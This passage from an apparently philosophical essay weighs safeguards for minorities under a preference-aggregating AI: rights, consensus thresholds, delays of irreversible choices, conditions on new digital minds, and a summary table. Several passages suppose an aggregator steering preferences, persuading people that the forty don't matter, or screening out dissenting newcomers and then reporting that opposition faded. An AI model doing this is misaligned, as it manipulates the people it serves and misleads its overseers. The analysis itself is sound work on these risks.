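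### Combining the count with another standard

Baum's paper for GCRI suggests limiting what the count decides. For example, an AI could mainly maximise total experienced utility, meaning how good people's experiences are, and follow society's preferences wherever doing so doesn't reduce that total significantly. If $U(y)$ is the total under option $y$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that designers consider insignificant, the count may choose only from

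$$\{\,y:U(y)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_z U(z)\,\}$$

This would stop C2 from gaining control of C1's AI by massacre if the new majority wanted something terrible for everyone's welfare. It wouldn't necessarily prevent the massacre itself, because the standard depends only on total utility.

If satisfied wishes measure experienced utility, the forty lose under the hybrid whether the second standard or the count decides. KEEP provides only 42% of ENLARGE's total, so KEEP can't win the count unless designers consider a 58% loss insignificant. Without ENLARGE, an 8% tolerance is enough to put KEEP on the ballot, but PHASE OUT then wins by 60 votes to 40.

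Baum offers total utility only as an example, and notes that people could manipulate it too, by altering beings' capacity for experience. A hybrid whose second standard included rights would do better for the forty, but designers would have to decide which rights people have.

### Delaying what nobody can undo

Designers who don't trust their own answers could have the aggregator put off permanent choices. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many of these early, especially ones that could by mistake leave people unwilling to reverse them. They would leave time for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on what it concludes. Until some date, a strict version would let the aggregator choose only options from which people could still reach the alternatives.

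This rule favours KEEP whether or not the forty's wants are as good as anybody else's. A society that chooses KEEP can still phase the group out later. After PHASE OUT, it might be able to create more people with costly wants, but it couldn't bring back the community, and there might be nobody left who wanted to. ENLARGE is hard to undo too, because the extra 120 people would have a right not to be killed.

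Under the total rule, waiting one generation by choosing KEEP over PHASE OUT gives up 80 points. If there is a 10% chance that ending the group would be a mistake worth 1,000 points, the expected loss from ending it is 100, so it is better to wait. But compared with ENLARGE, waiting gives up 1,280 points, which avoiding the same mistake wouldn't justify even if the mistake were certain. An aggregator that only weighs gains against losses will therefore stop waiting whenever waiting gives up enough points, so the date has to be binding.

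The rule can't cover every irreversible effect. Any housing policy changes which children are born, so designers would have to protect broad possibilities and accept the loss of particular ones. The delay itself can also have irreversible effects, such as deaths from a curable disease. The aggregator could also use the delay to persuade everybody that the forty don't matter, unless the rule counts losing the will to object as an irreversible change.

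The right length for a delay depends on whether we measure it in human time or in time as digital minds experience it. A society of digital minds running a thousand times as fast as humans would live through a thousand years in one of ours. If it had one violent upheaval per century of its own time, a human would live through ten a year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and protections, so the institutions that guarantee the delay would have to be in place before it begins.

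### Conditions on new minds

Most of these safeguards protect people who already exist. Bostrom and Shulman also propose conditions on which digital minds to create, though they present all their propositions as tentative:

- Designers should make minds that can judge their own creation likely to approve of it, and should treat them accordingly.
- They should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.
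- They should prefer minds whose preferences, taken together, don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population or of other minds that will exist.

The second condition guards against the obvious abuse of the first, which is to design minds that welcome their own suffering. This is a real improvement, because engineered approval is weak evidence of fair treatment. But minds that wish for stars would easily satisfy all three conditions, if they can judge their creation at all. They can approve of it, they needn't be miserable, and nobody objects to there being ten stars. The conditions therefore restrict the kinds of minds the aggregator may add without limiting their number.

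If we apply the same conditions to the next generation of humans, people whose wants take a lot of resources to satisfy pass the first two. They get eight of their ten wishes and would probably be glad to be alive. They have trouble with the third because the budget can't satisfy everyone's wishes in KEEP, so their wants conflict with other people's. Newcomers whose wants take few resources don't create this conflict. The third condition, which is meant to prevent conflict, therefore gives the aggregator another reason to choose PHASE OUT.

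The condition can also screen out dissenters. In a society of slaveholders, a newcomer who opposed slavery would be in strong conflict with the existing population. Bostrom and Shulman would give the condition more weight for minds with greater power or higher moral status. That makes sense for a mind that could conquer everyone else, but it also means the condition counts most heavily against the newcomers most able to end an injustice.

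Screening who is created can reduce opposition without silencing anybody. Suppose a fifth of the population objects to how the aggregator treats the forty, and the aggregator creates only newcomers who don't object. If a third of the population is new in each generation, and objectors die at the same rate as others, their share falls to about 6% after three generations, and the aggregator could then report that opposition had faded.

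Bostrom and Shulman's reason for the condition suggests a narrower reading. They want to preserve at least the possibility of a broadly satisfactory arrangement. On that reading, designers would avoid only minds that leave no room for compromise, such as one that needs every star in the galaxy. The forty's successors would pass, since KEEP gives everyone at least eight wishes. The opponent of slavery would pass only if an arrangement could be satisfactory without satisfying the slaveholders. Designers need a view about what people are entitled to before they can say that it could.

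### A group that seeks to harm others

Suppose ten of the hundred people want to hurt the other ninety. The right not to be killed still allows the aggregator to lock up attackers, though it would need an exception for cases where only killing an attacker would save the victims. The ten should keep the right to have children, because their children may not share their aims.

Several other safeguards protect this group too well. At a 95% threshold, the ten can block any policy for restraining them. Cederborg's rule excludes their wish to hurt Steve, but it might also exclude Steve's wish to have them locked up, because that is a preference about them that they don't approve of. The rule needs an exception for wishes to stop rights violations. Group priority might reward the ten for being frustrated. If they have 10 points of welfare in total and the others have 900, a small gain for the ten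 counts about nine times as much as the same gain for the rest.

Yampolskiy recognises a similar danger, that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that supports them all, though he expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people have left it. They could use a guaranteed share to carry out the sabotage. The third condition on new minds is right here, because it discourages creating more people who want to hurt others. Trying to change the ten's minds also seems reasonable, so a complete ban on influencing preferences would be too strict.

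The exceptions are dangerous for the forty, because the sixty could describe a large claim on land as harm. People should lose protection only for attacking others or preparing to attack them, not for wanting things that leave less for everybody else.

### A group that shrinks by its own choices

Neither prohibition applies in the earlier case where thirty of the forty freely choose to have children whose wants are easy to satisfy. Cederborg's rule would rightly discard the other ten's wish that the thirty choose differently, because it is a preference about the thirty.

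Protections for groups do worse. If the reserve stays at 1,600 units when the group has only ten people, each has 160 units, though 50 would satisfy every wish they have. A share for each person avoids this waste. Group priority with a logarithm would still favour having 27 or 28 people with wants that take many units to satisfy, so the aggregator would have a reason to create more of them or to put pressure on the thirty. A rule that protects a group's size can also easily end up preventing members from leaving.

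A ban on irreversible choices would have the same effect if it applied to families, so it should bind the aggregator and not the parents. The aggregator would still have to show that it hadn't steered the thirty by making costly wants hard to satisfy. A guaranteed share makes that easier to show, because parents would know that any child of theirs would have enough.

### A group that nobody listed

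Designers can't list every group in advance. Suppose they draw up their list in 2030, and by 2060 machines have made the world so noisy that satisfying people who want quiet takes a lot of resources. Nobody in 2030 thought of these people as a group, so a reserve for listed groups leaves them out. Rights against killing and forced birth prevention still protect them, as do personal shares, because these don't depend on belonging to a group.

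Letting groups register later creates a different problem, because people can gain weight by splitting into smaller groups. With a square root for $g$, the sixty contribute about 24.5 to the score as one group. If they register as six clubs of ten, they contribute 60, although nobody's life has changed. Refusing to give new groups any weight removes the incentive to split, but people who want quiet then lose their protection. Whoever controls the list could also merge the sixty and the forty. KEEP would then score $\sqrt{920}\approx30.3$, below PHASE OUT's 31.6.

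A rule about what the aggregator does can protect groups without listing them. Inspectors could check whether a plan scores well because it makes people with any particular trait rarer. That would catch PHASE OUT in 2030 and a less obvious version of it in 2060. But most policies make some trait rarer, so inspectors would have to decide which cases matter, perhaps against the judgment of a system that understands the consequences far better than they do.

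### The safeguards against the four routes

The table shows what each safeguard would do for an existing group such as the forty, assuming that somebody can enforce it.

| Safeguard | Killing | Preventing births | Changing preferences | Outnumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right against killing | Blocks it | No | No | No |
| Right against forced birth prevention | No | Blocks force, but not inducements | No | No |
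| Consensus threshold | If the group is large enough to object | If the group is large enough to object | Unless persuasion removes the objections | Only if the group can block the growth in time |
| Say over preferences about oneself | Blocks hostile wishes as a reason | If it covers future children | Not if the motive is concern | No |
| Veto by an earlier saved state | No | No | For digital minds | No |
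| Separate universes | Removes some motives | Removes some motives | No | Protects life inside, but not influence outside |
| Personal share of resources | No | No | No | Protects resources, but not votes |
| Reserve for a group and its successors | Removes the gain in resources | Removes the gain in resources | Removes the gain in resources | Protects resources, but not votes |
| Priority for groups | May allow all but a remnant to go | May allow all but a remnant to go | May allow all but a remnant to go | No |
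| Count limited by another standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| Delay of irreversible choices | Until the delay ends | Until the delay ends | If it covers the will to object | Until the delay ends |
| Conditions on new minds | No | No, and may encourage it | No | Limits the kind of newcomer, but not the number |
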